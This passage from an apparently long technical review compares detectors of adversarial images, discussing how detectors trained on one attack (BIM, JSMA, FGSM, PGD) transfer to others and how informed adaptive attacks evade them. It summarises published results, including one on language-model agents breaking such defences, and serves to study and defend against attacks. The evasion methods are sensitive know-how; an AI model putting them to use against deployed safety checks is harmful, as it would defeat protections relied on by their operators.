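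These scores are probably too high, because each detector was tested on the same underlying images it had trained on, with a different attack, so it had already seen the clean ones. On skin photographs, a detector trained on FGSM scored 0.987 on new FGSM images, while the PGD-trained detector scored 1.00 on FGSM. Training on PGD should not normally give better detection of FGSM than training on FGSM itself. All the attacks worked within an L-infinity limit, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a detector would work against JSMA.

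Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, detect attacks without using the attacked network's response. They pass each image through a separate network, SimCLR, which learned to describe images without labels, and train a linear classifier on the 2,048 numbers it outputs. On SVHN, five pairs of clean and attacked images were enough for over 85% accuracy against L-infinity PGD. They report that their detectors generalise well to unseen kinds of attack.

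Their method can also distinguish between attacks. With 25 examples of each of eight attacks on ImageNet, a linear classifier using the same 2,048 numbers identified the attack correctly more than 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. None of the eight limits only the number of changed pixels, as JSMA does, although newer detector studies such as *USAD* include such attacks. The result means that attacked images can share a trace and still carry signs of the particular attack. A detector trained on a single attack could learn either, because its training data doesn't separate them.

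## The view that detectors learn the marks of one attack

Some researchers doubt that a detector trained on one attack learns much about others. Attacked images differ from clean ones in several ways, and the easiest difference to learn may be specific to the attack. For BIM that would be faint noise over the whole image, and for JSMA a few isolated pixels at extreme values.

### What the training images leave undecided

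Take a row of nine grey pixels, all at 0.4. An attack like BIM, with an ε of 0.03, might leave them alternating between 0.43 and 0.37. An attack like JSMA might turn the middle pixel white and leave the rest alone. Three simple measurements compare each pixel with its neighbour:

| Row | Neighbouring pairs that differ | Largest difference | Sum of the differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
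| BIM-like | 8 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| JSMA-like | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Suppose a detector learns from clean and BIM-like rows and puts its threshold halfway between them. All three measurements separate these rows perfectly, so the training data doesn't determine which one the detector uses. If it counts differing pairs, its threshold is 4 and it misses the JSMA-like row. If it uses the largest difference or the sum, it catches that row easily. If the detector trained on JSMA-like rows instead, counting pairs would catch the BIM-like rows, and the other two measurements would miss them.

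The problem is worse with real photographs. Their edges already produce large differences between neighbouring pixels, so BIM's small changes don't noticeably alter the largest difference in the image. A detector trained on the pixels of BIM images then has to rely on faint noise in smooth areas, but JSMA leaves most smooth areas untouched.

*Feature Squeezing* says that detectors trained on attacked images need many of them and tend to overfit to the attacks that produced them. It criticises two detectors from 2017 on these grounds. Metzen and colleagues attached a small convolutional network to a middle layer of the classifier and trained it on clean and attacked images, with the classifier's own weights frozen. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier's last layer and retrained the whole network, which somewhat reduced its accuracy on clean images. The paper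 doesn't test its claim about overfitting, but some of the earlier results for detectors trained on FGSM are consistent with it, such as LID's near-chance score on BIM for one CIFAR-100 network.

Detection is in this respect an open-set problem, meaning that a classifier must handle inputs from a group absent from its training data. A detector trained on clean images and BIM images has no training examples of JSMA images, which belong to neither group. Training fixes the boundary between the two training groups but provides little information about where it should lie for other images.

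One way to avoid this is to describe only the clean images and flag anything that departs from them. In the example, a detector that flags any row with a single differing pair would catch both attacks without training on either, but it would also flag a clean row with a speck of dust on it.

### Squeezing out one kind of change

Feature squeezing works this way. The detector simplifies the image, runs the classifier on both versions and compares the two sets of softmax outputs. If p and q are the outputs for the original and the simplified image, the score is

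|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₘ − qₘ|

The score ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. Outputs of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0) give a score of 1.4. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean training images score above it, which requires no attacked images.

They tested two main ways of simplifying an image, and each suits a different kind of change. Reducing the bit depth rounds every pixel to the nearest of a smaller set of levels. Four bits give 16 levels, spaced 1/15 apart, so 0.43 and 0.37 both round to 0.4 and the BIM-like row becomes clean again. The white pixel in the JSMA-like row is already at a permitted level, so it stays white.

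Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. With a window of three pixels, any window that contains the white pixel also contains two grey ones, so the median is grey and the white pixel disappears. In the BIM-like row, each 0.43 inside the row lies between two pixels at 0.37 and becomes 0.37, while each 0.37 becomes 0.43, so the noise changes position but stays as strong as before.

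The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked images after squeezing, and the share of successful attacks that each squeezer detected when used alone. The JSMA figures are for attacks aimed at the next class in numerical order. A dash means there is no figure.

| Dataset and squeezer | Accuracy on BIM | Accuracy on JSMA | BIM caught | JSMA caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, no squeezing | 9% | 27% | – | – |
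| MNIST, 1-bit depth | 87% | 50% | 97.9% | 100% |
| MNIST, 2-bit depth | – | – | 6.4% | 96.9% |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 16% | 62% | 27.7% | 93.8% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 14% | 82% | 10.6% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, no squeezing | 8% | 0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 1-bit depth | – | – | 7.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2-bit depth | – | – | 17.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit depth | – | – | 25.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit depth | 29% | 23% | 15.0% | 4.1% |
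| CIFAR-10, 5-bit depth | 13% | 21% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 56% | 84% | 55.0% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 3×3 median | – | – | 25.0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local means | 46% | 44% | 52.5% | 24.5% |

The non-local means filter averages similar patches from a wider area of the image. Each detection rate is based on about 50 attacked images or fewer, so differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful.

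As expected, rounding MNIST images to 1 bit lets the model classify most BIM images correctly but few JSMA ones, and median smoothing does the opposite. The 1-bit filter works because most pixels in a digit are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 doesn't move them past the 0.5 cut-off. With 2 bits, the levels are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a background pixel that BIM has raised to 0.3 rounds up to 1/3. This probably explains why the 2-bit filter catches so few BIM images.

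Photographs have pixels at every level of brightness, so rounding doesn't reliably remove even very faint noise from them. BIM changed CIFAR-10 pixels by 0.008, while the levels at 4 bits are 0.067 apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, about one pixel in eight crosses a rounding boundary and changes by the full 0.067, so the average change is as large as it was before rounding. The 2×2 median was the best squeezer on CIFAR-10 for both attacks, so the two attacks call for different filters only on the digits.

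It also fails for detection on MNIST, where the 1-bit filter caught every successful JSMA image although it restored few correct labels. The detector flags an image if filtering shifts the softmax outputs enough, even if the label stays wrong, and the threshold for this filter was a low score of 0.0005. JSMA images tend to have modest confidence, so a small disturbance can shift their outputs that far. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack also changes few pixels, but the classifier gave the wrong labels on these images 99.99% confidence, and the 1-bit filter caught only about 56% of them.

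Low confidence can also help JSMA images escape detection. If an attacked image gives the correct class a probability of p, and squeezing makes the classifier certain of that class, the score is 2(1 − p). When p is 0.3, the score is 1.4. On CIFAR-10, this is above the 2×2 median's threshold of 1.13 but far below the 3×3 median's threshold of 1.94, which is so high because that filter blurs clean images heavily. This would explain why the detection rate for JSMA drops from 83.7% with the 2×2 median to 4.1% with the 3×3 median. The 3×3 median still caught 75% of the high-confidence images from the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack aimed at the next class.

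An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can run several squeezers and use the highest score. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter and the 2×2 median together caught 97.9% of BIM images and all the JSMA images. On CIFAR-10, the best combination had three squeezers, but it did no better on these two attacks than the 2×2 median alone. The researchers picked each combination by its results on all the attacks, so the choice of squeezers depended on the attacks, although the thresholds did not.

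They were surprised that BIM, an early attack, was among the hardest to catch in colour images. They suspect it makes larger changes than newer attacks do. Their measurements don't support this for BIM on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack made larger changes than BIM, measured by either L-infinity or L2, yet the 2×2 median filter caught at least 98% of its images.

### A detector built for sparse changes

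Even if each attack leaves its own mark, a detector might work against a family of attacks that leave similar marks. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, built a detector called AEPecker for attacks that change few pixels. The pixels these attacks alter tend to have extreme values and to be scattered across the image.

AEPecker first tries to repair the image:

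1. It marks every colour value that is close to 0 or 1, but ignores high values in pixels that are bright in all three channels, since these often belong to sky.
2. It removes large connected areas from the marked set, because altered pixels rarely form them.
3. It fills in what remains from the surrounding pixels, a technique known as inpainting.

For example, an attack might change a pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). If the upper limit is 0.8, only 0.96 counts as extreme, so inpainting replaces it.

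The original and the repaired image then go through a Siamese network, which consists of two identical subnetworks with the same weights. If D is the distance between their outputs, training minimises

(1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, m − D)²

where Y is 0 for a clean image and 1 for an attacked one, and m is a margin that the designer chooses. With m at 1, a distance of 0.2 costs 0.02 for a clean image and 0.32 for an attacked one. Training thus brings the two outputs together for clean images and pushes them apart for attacked ones.

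Zuo and colleagues trained AEPecker on either JSMA or the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack and tested it on both. They used 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images for training and 1,000 of each for testing. The detection rates were:

| Dataset | Trained on | JSMA caught | Carlini–Wagner L0 caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L0 | 98.7% | 97.1% |
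| MNIST | JSMA | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L0 | 95.4% | 99.5% |

The detectors kept nearly all of their ability when tested on the other attack, even though the two attacks had targeted different classifiers. On MNIST, training on the other attack raised the number of missed JSMA images from 3 to 46 in a thousand, and of missed Carlini–Wagner images from 5 to 37. On CIFAR-10, the JSMA-trained detector caught more Carlini–Wagner images than the detector trained on them did. That result is hard to interpret, because Zuo and colleagues give no false-positive rates for the cross-attack tests, and a detector that flags more clean images will usually catch more attacks too.

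Repairing the image also worked as a defence by itself. On CIFAR-10, at the best settings for each attack, it raised the classifier's accuracy from zero to 96.1% on JSMA images and 87.3% on Carlini–Wagner images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 95.6%. Median smoothing reached 85.3% and 79.8% respectively. The best setting for JSMA repaired only bright values, presumably because this version of the attack only brightens pixels. Marking dark values for repair as well could lower accuracy to 63.2%.

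Detection didn't depend on a successful repair, however. When Zuo and colleagues replaced inpainting with bit-depth reduction, the classifier still mislabelled most JSMA images and over 40% of Carlini–Wagner ones. The Siamese network still detected 99.6% of the JSMA images and 99.4% of the Carlini–Wagner ones, with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. Zuo and colleagues report that feature squeezing with bit-depth reduction alone detected 4.1% and 36.5%, respectively. The comparison isn't quite even, because AEPecker was trained on sparse attacks and feature squeezing wasn't. But it suggests that AEPecker learns to recognise the sparse pattern in the pixels, since the Siamese network never receives the classifier's outputs.

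AEPecker should therefore fail against BIM, at least on colour images. A BIM change of 0.008 takes a value from 0.62 to 0.628 at most, far from the limit, so inpainting would repair almost the same pixels as in the clean image. The difference between the image before and after repair would then look like that of a clean image. The prediction is less certain on MNIST, because BIM brightens parts of the black background, which could break it into small dark patches that inpainting then tries to fill. Zuo and colleagues didn't test any L-infinity attack and left the question to future work.

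### The same training attack, different features

A detector's features can also make it fail on a new attack, regardless of its training data. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023) compared three detectors in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*. All three learned from clean images and FGSM images and used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

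Their own detector follows an image through a residual network. Each block of such a network adds a correction to the activations it receives:

xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ)

An image that starts close to clean images of one class but ends up in another class must at some point receive different corrections than those images do. The detector records two numbers per block, so even a network with 50 blocks gives only 100 numbers. The first is the average squared entry of the correction. The second is the correction's cosine with a vector of ones, which is 1 when all the entries are equal and positive, and lower when they vary or differ in sign. For a correction of (1, 2, 2), the two numbers are 3 and about 0.96.

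The second detector, the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, also uses activations. The third uses the image itself instead of the network, and calculates statistics that describe natural photographs. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on FGSM, with accuracy after training on the test attack in brackets. Half the images in each test set were clean.

| Test attack | Network corrections | Mahalanobis | Image statistics |
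| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIM | 96.0% (97.5%) | 77.2% (86.8%) | 93.9% (95.0%) |
| Auto-PGD | 89.3% (94.1%) | 77.3% (82.1%) | 92.1% (94.3%) |
| AutoAttack | 85.1% (88.9%) | 72.1% (80.5%) | 51.8% (88.8%) |
| DeepFool | 91.0% (100.0%) | 80.1% (91.5%) | 51.4% (99.8%) |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 93.2% (98.0%) | 79.9% (85.6%) | 50.8% (93.9%) |
| HopSkipJump | 93.0% (99.9%) | 79.7% (85.5%) | 52.1% (99.7%) |
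| Boundary Attack | 90.9% (96.6%) | 79.3% (80.2%) | 59.9% (92.1%) |

HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack need only the classifier's answers, not its gradients. The detector based on image statistics transferred almost perfectly from FGSM to its close relatives BIM and Auto-PGD, but did little or no better than chance on the other attacks. It detected those attacks very well after training on them, so they do leave marks in the image, but the marks differ from FGSM's. The detector based on network corrections kept 82% to 97% of its advantage over chance on every attack.

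Since the training attack was the same throughout, the contrast must come from the features. It supports the idea that attacks have more in common in the network's response than in the pixels, but also the sceptics' doubts about any detector that works from pixels. The image-statistics detector failed on AutoAttack even though AutoAttack obeyed the same L-infinity limit as FGSM and includes Auto-PGD, so similar limits don't guarantee transfer.

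Results on other networks were less clear-cut. On CIFAR-100, the network-corrections detector was 97.0% accurate on Carlini–Wagner images when trained on that attack but 78.2% accurate when it wasn't, so it kept only about 60% of its advantage over chance. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the image-statistics detector reached 72% to 73% on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images. None of the attacks was sparse, so the experiment doesn't cover JSMA. The closest evidence for the basic iterative method and JSMA is still the success of Monteiro and colleagues' detector, which also worked from network outputs.

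Karkar and colleagues found a sign of overfitting in their own method too. They trained the classifier to keep its corrections as small as possible, so that clean images would follow more uniform paths. When the training and test attacks were the same, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 1.5 points for their detector and 8.3 for the Mahalanobis detector. With unseen attacks, the gains were smaller, and accuracy sometimes fell. They argue that the change made the features of the training attack less varied, so the detector fit that attack too closely.

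The extra training also allowed a test with no attacked images in the training data. Karkar and colleagues flagged any image whose total correction was unusually small or large compared with clean images, and report that this caught a high share of images from some attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. This is another answer to the open-set problem, but they report the high share only for some attacks, so clean images alone don't guarantee a feature that every attack disturbs.

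### A diffusion model and unseen attacks

A more powerful way of processing the image doesn't necessarily improve transfer. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024), in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*, used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They ran this process backwards to turn each image into noise, then forwards to recover a version of the image. Because the model had been trained on ordinary images, they expected attacked images to come back slightly different. They then trained a standard image classifier to tell the recovered versions of clean and attacked images apart.

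The method worked well when it was trained and tested on the same attack. On ImageNet, accuracy on PGD images was 93.2% at an ε of 1/255 and 99.8% at 8/255. Accuracy was 93.3% for DeepFool and 88.9% for Carlini–Wagner. The diffusion step was essential for detecting weak attacks. When Lorenz and colleagues cut the denoising steps from 1,000 to 250, accuracy on the weakest PGD images fell to 53%, about the same as guessing.

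They then trained a single detector on five attacks together (FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner), using an ε of 1/255 for the attacks that have that parameter. The detector transferred well to stronger versions of the same attacks, but they describe its transfer to unforeseen attacks as "very low", so training on several attacks didn't produce a general detector.

Another of their experiments suggests why. A classifier trained to identify the attack behind each recovered image was very accurate for attacks that use only the target's outputs, but it often confused PGD with AutoAttack and DeepFool with Carlini–Wagner, two pairs of closely related attacks. So the recovered images carry signs of the attack, and those signs are more alike when the attacks work in similar ways. A large image classifier can use any pattern in its input, including these signs, whereas the detector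 of Karkar and colleagues uses only two numbers per block.

The choice of training attack made a difference even here. Lorenz and colleagues report that a detector trained only on DeepFool transferred well to the other white-box attacks. DeepFool makes very small changes, so training on it may force the detector to draw a tight boundary around the clean images, as training on JSMA may have done for Monteiro and colleagues' detector on MNIST. The good transfer from weak to strong versions of the same attack fits this explanation. But a tight boundary helps only if the new attack disturbs the same features. PGD and DeepFool both spread their changes over the image. Lorenz and colleagues did not test BIM or JSMA.

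## The view that fixed attacks are the wrong test

BIM and JSMA are fixed procedures that don't take detectors into account. An attacker who knows about a detector can instead search for a change that both fools the classifier and escapes detection. Critics argue that this, called an adaptive attack, is the only real test of security. In their view, transfer between BIM and JSMA measures how well a detector detects known attacks, which is a weaker property than security.

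Security depends on the worst case. If c(a) is the share of attack a's images that a detector catches, then

lowest c(a) over all possible attacks ≤ lowest c(a) over the tested attacks

Test results therefore give only an upper limit on security. Suppose a detector catches 95% of BIM images and 90% of JSMA images. An attacker who can test both versions of each image against the detector, and use whichever one escapes, gets between 10% and 15% of the images through, depending on how much the misses overlap. An attacker who also tries other methods might get all of them through.

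### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, using their own L2 attack and three levels of attacker knowledge. An unaware attacker knows the classifier but not that there is a detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the type of detector and the training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. A fully informed attacker knows everything about the classifier and the detector.

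Six of the ten detectors did much worse against the unaware attacker than researchers had believed. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped noticeably only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also describe tests of five detectors against an attacker with limited knowledge, and the attack succeeded against all five.

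The table covers those five. Grosse and colleagues' detector adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier, while Gong and colleagues train a separate network to detect adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors. One measures how typical an image's activations are of its predicted class, and the other switches off random neurons and checks whether the outputs vary. The last two columns show how much the average L2 size of a fully informed attacker's changes had to increase.

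| Detector | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Extra change needed, MNIST | Extra change needed, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false positives | 10% | under 5% |
| Gong | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false positives | 13% | under 5% |
| Metzen | – | 81% caught, 28% false positives | – | 34% |
| Feinman, typical activations | effective | ineffective | 86% | – |
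| Feinman, random neurons | 75% caught | 95% caught | 80% | about five times the size |

Carlini and Wagner regard the random-neuron detector as the only one they didn't completely break. The informed attack still evaded it 98% of the time, and the altered CIFAR-10 images looked unchanged to a person.

These four detectors would have looked excellent if they had been tested only on simple attacks such as FGSM and JSMA. The Grosse, Gong and Metzen detectors caught about 99% or more of FGSM and JSMA images, and the random-neuron detector caught 96% of them on MNIST with a false-positive rate below 1%. But the Metzen detector did badly against a stronger attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

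To test Grosse and colleagues' detector against an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half and trained a defended network on each half. They attacked one network and tried the resulting images on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with a mean L2 distortion of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, it succeeded equally often, with a mean distortion of 5.1. The fully informed attack needed a distortion of only 2.26, but almost all of the increase came from the attacker's lack of access to the target network rather than from the detector.

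### Why digits flatter a detector

Several defences that helped on MNIST did little or nothing on CIFAR-10. One of Feinman and colleagues' detectors relies on attacked images producing unusual activations in the network, but on CIFAR-10 the attacked image's activations were more typical than the original's 80% of the time.

Another of the ten, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relies on a misleading signal created by the dataset. It uses principal components, the directions in which images vary, ordered from most to least variation. Attacked digits had unusually large values on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the edges of the images, which are almost always black in clean digits and slightly brighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

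They conclude that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. This is evidence against the idea that every successful attack must produce an abnormal response. The usual attacks could still leave a common trace, since they are not designed to hide one.

### Thirteen defences that had faced informed attackers

Researchers took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including several detectors, and circumvented them all. Most of the defences added no robustness. For twelve of the thirteen, the designers confirmed the results.

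Almost all of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, but the attacks were weak. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own defence.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace a person, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. Their informal "no-free-lunch" argument is that for any fixed attack, however sophisticated, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

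Later work qualifies the claim about automation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents built on language models could break defences. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved considerably since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can now do. But even a much better agent's failure to break a defence wouldn't prove that nobody else could.

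### Attackers who use stock tools

Someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it may not know that a detector exists. Against that person, the defender needs a detector that works on many different attacks. Experiments on detectors can't establish how common such attackers are.

Detectors can be very effective in this setting. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), attacks that were not designed to evade a detector fooled undefended models about 70% of the time on average. Adding a detector cut that rate to between 5% and 8%. Most of the attacks were made on models from other training runs.

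A simple filter can also force an attacker who doesn't know about it to make larger changes to an image. One of the ten defences that Carlini and Wagner tested blurs the image by averaging each 3-by-3 block of pixels. It stopped 80% of attacks that had only just fooled the classifier, and an unaware attacker needed changes three times as large to get past it reliably. But an attacker who knew all about the defence needed no larger changes than before.

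Some attackers know about the detector but can't see inside the classifier, so they must learn from its answers to many queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports a detector for such attacks that caught all six adaptive versions tested, within three queries on average, and cut their success rate to zero. The same attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against two earlier detectors. This is good evidence that attackers who know about a detector can't always defeat it. But an attacker with the classifier's weights can run BIM or JSMA without sending any queries.

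### Training a detector against informed attackers

A more ambitious reply is to train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) do this in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* with a method called RADAR. The detector is an image network with two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". It is first trained to recognise ordinary PGD images. It is then trained on equal numbers of clean images and images optimised to fool both the classifier and the current detector, so the attacks adapt as the detector improves.

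Lapid and colleagues tested six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 classes from ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255. Before the extra training, every detector had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD, but most scored 0.00 on informed attacks. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, informed attacks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and attack. After the extra training, ROC-AUC on informed attacks was at least 0.94, and no attack succeeded more than 6% of the time.

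An attacker with a limit of 16/255 can make any change that a smaller limit allows, so the best possible attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. When Lapid and colleagues varied the limit, however, attacks generally succeeded less often at larger limits, with success rates reaching 17%. The attacks at 16/255 must therefore have missed some examples that would have worked. The researchers also found that the attacker's progress stalled early after RADAR training. They interpret this as robustness, but an attack badly suited to the detector would also stall.

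RADAR was not tested against sparse attacks, so its results don't show how well it would detect a JSMA-like attacker. Two of its three designers work at DeepKeep, an AI security company, and there appears to be no published independent test. An earlier detector trained on similar principles was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. They had expected it to hold, but their attacks seriously weakened it without defeating it completely. At a 5% false-positive rate, its robust accuracy (broadly, the share of images on which the attacker fails) fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

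Newer results are also well short of RADAR's. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against a fully informed attack, the detector on its own had a robust accuracy of 21% to 23% with 5% false positives. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second copy of the classifier to give the correct label on images designed to fool both networks. Their detector flags an image when the second network gives too little probability to the first one's answer. On CIFAR-10, with about 5% false positives, 57% of successful L-infinity attacks escaped detection, compared with 99.8% without the training against informed attacks.

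A detector can work against several fixed attacks and still fail against an attack aimed at it. In Yang and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks, the Mahalanobis detector transferred fully to BIM and JSMA. But when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked a simplified version of that detector directly, every successful attack on CIFAR-10 escaped detection.

### What a cross-attack table can still show

A low score in a cross-attack table is still strong evidence against a detector. If the detector misses BIM or JSMA images made by someone who doesn't know it exists, an informed attacker can use the same images.

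A high score is useful evidence about attackers who rely on stock tools, provided that the attacks in the table are different enough. Tramèr and colleagues warn that very similar attacks, such as BIM and PGD, are unlikely to give very different results. A table with five variants of BIM is therefore a narrower test than one with just BIM and JSMA. Comparing results across different attacks can also help identify the features a detector relies on, as when the image-statistics detector transferred from FGSM to BIM but not to DeepFool.

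The attacks in a table can also be adaptive. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their detector against informed PGD and then tested it on other informed attacks. On CIFAR-10, two unfamiliar L-infinity attacks escaped detection about as often as PGD did, at 57% to 58%, but an L2 attack escaped 96% of the time. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the L2 attack escaped less often than the L-infinity ones, at 38% against 51%. An informed attacker can choose the kind of change as well as how to hide it, so a secure detector must withstand informed attacks of many kinds. Neither this detector nor RADAR has been tested against an informed attack that changes only a few pixels.

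## Whether detection depends on where the attack stops

BIM-A and JSMA leave different patterns on an image, but both stop just past the boundary between two classes, while BIM-B continues further into the wrong class. If a detector responds mainly to how far past the boundary an image lies, its response to BIM-A could be closer to its response to JSMA than to BIM-B. Feinman and colleagues found this similarity between BIM-A and JSMA in one of the two features their detector uses.

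### Density and uncertainty

Kernel density measures how close an image's activations lie to those of real images with the same label. Let φ(x) be the activations in the last hidden layer and t the class that the network predicts. The density is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. At a distance of σ it contributes 0.37, and at 2σ only 0.018. If an attack makes the network label a dog as a cat, the image's activations should lie far from those of real cats, and its density should be low.

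Density is less useful when the attacked image lands close to real images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. Dropout, normally a training technique, switches off random neurons. They leave it on while classifying and run each image through the network 50 times. If ŷ₁ to ŷ_T are the softmax outputs and ȳ is their average, the uncertainty is

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ

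with T at 50. This is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes, and the detector uses the average per class. Two passes with outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) give an average of 0.04, while (0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.03) give 0.0001.

Logistic regression joins the two features. With u and d for the uncertainty and density after rescaling to a common range, the detector's score is

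1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁u + w₂d)))

Training sets the three weights. Because each feature has a single weight, the score can either rise or fall with uncertainty, but it can't flag both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty.

### Two runs of BIM with opposite effects

Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its own original. The table shows how often uncertainty rose and how often density fell:

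| Attack | MNIST, uncertainty rose | MNIST, density fell | CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, density fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

On CIFAR-10, BIM-A and BIM-B are 79 percentage points apart on uncertainty, while BIM-A and JSMA are only 10 points apart. On density, the gaps are 22 and 15 points. On MNIST, BIM-A and JSMA are almost identical on both features, and BIM-B again differs from them, mainly on uncertainty. For these features, changing BIM's stopping rule can therefore matter more than switching from BIM-A to JSMA.

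The size of BIM-B's changes doesn't explain its low uncertainty. Only 3.6% of the BIM-B images on CIFAR-10 had higher uncertainty than copies with random noise of the same average size. Feinman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attacks generally raise uncertainty, and don't discuss the 4.0% figure.

The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how the reversal can arise. Suppose that dropout raises the target's lead by 0.5 in half the passes and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half. (The effect is invented, and the same for every input.)

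| Input | Size of the lead | Uncertainty | BIM steps needed to change the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.30 | 0.0071 | 3 |
| BIM-A | 0.05 | 0.0150 | 1 |
| JSMA, θ = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0147 | 1 |
| BIM-B | 2.30 | 0.0018 | 6 |

A detector that flags any lead smaller than 1 in absolute value catches BIM-A and JSMA, passes the clean input and misses BIM-B. One that flags leads above 1.8 catches BIM-B but misses BIM-A and JSMA. Ranking the inputs by uncertainty gives the same order, because a small shift in the logits changes the probabilities a lot near the boundary and very little far from it. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) makes a similar point about entropy, another measure of uncertainty, which rises as an image approaches the boundary.

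Ma and colleagues give the same explanation for real networks. Their BIM-B ran for 50 steps, which probably took the images so far past the boundary that switching off half of a layer's neurons barely changed the prediction.

The last column matters for detectors that attack an image again and count the steps. *Attack as Defense* (2021) uses both BIM and JSMA to build such detectors, which rely on adversarial images usually needing fewer steps than clean ones. In the example, that holds for BIM-A and JSMA but not for BIM-B. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) reports a ROC-AUC of up to 0.997 on Carlini–Wagner images with a related method, but leaves high-confidence versions of the attack to future work.

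The density results are harder to explain. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST digits through BIM step by step. The density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. A longer run should therefore bring the image closer to real images of the wrong class, which fits the slightly weaker density signal for BIM-B on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the signal became stronger. Perhaps the extra steps pushed the activations beyond those of any real image.

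### A detector trained on all the attacks together

A detector never has the original image for comparison, so these shares are not detection rates. The combined detector had the following ROC-AUC when it had to separate attacked images from both clean and noisy ones:

| Dataset | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner L0 | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.926 |
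| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 0.811 | 0.954 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.855 |
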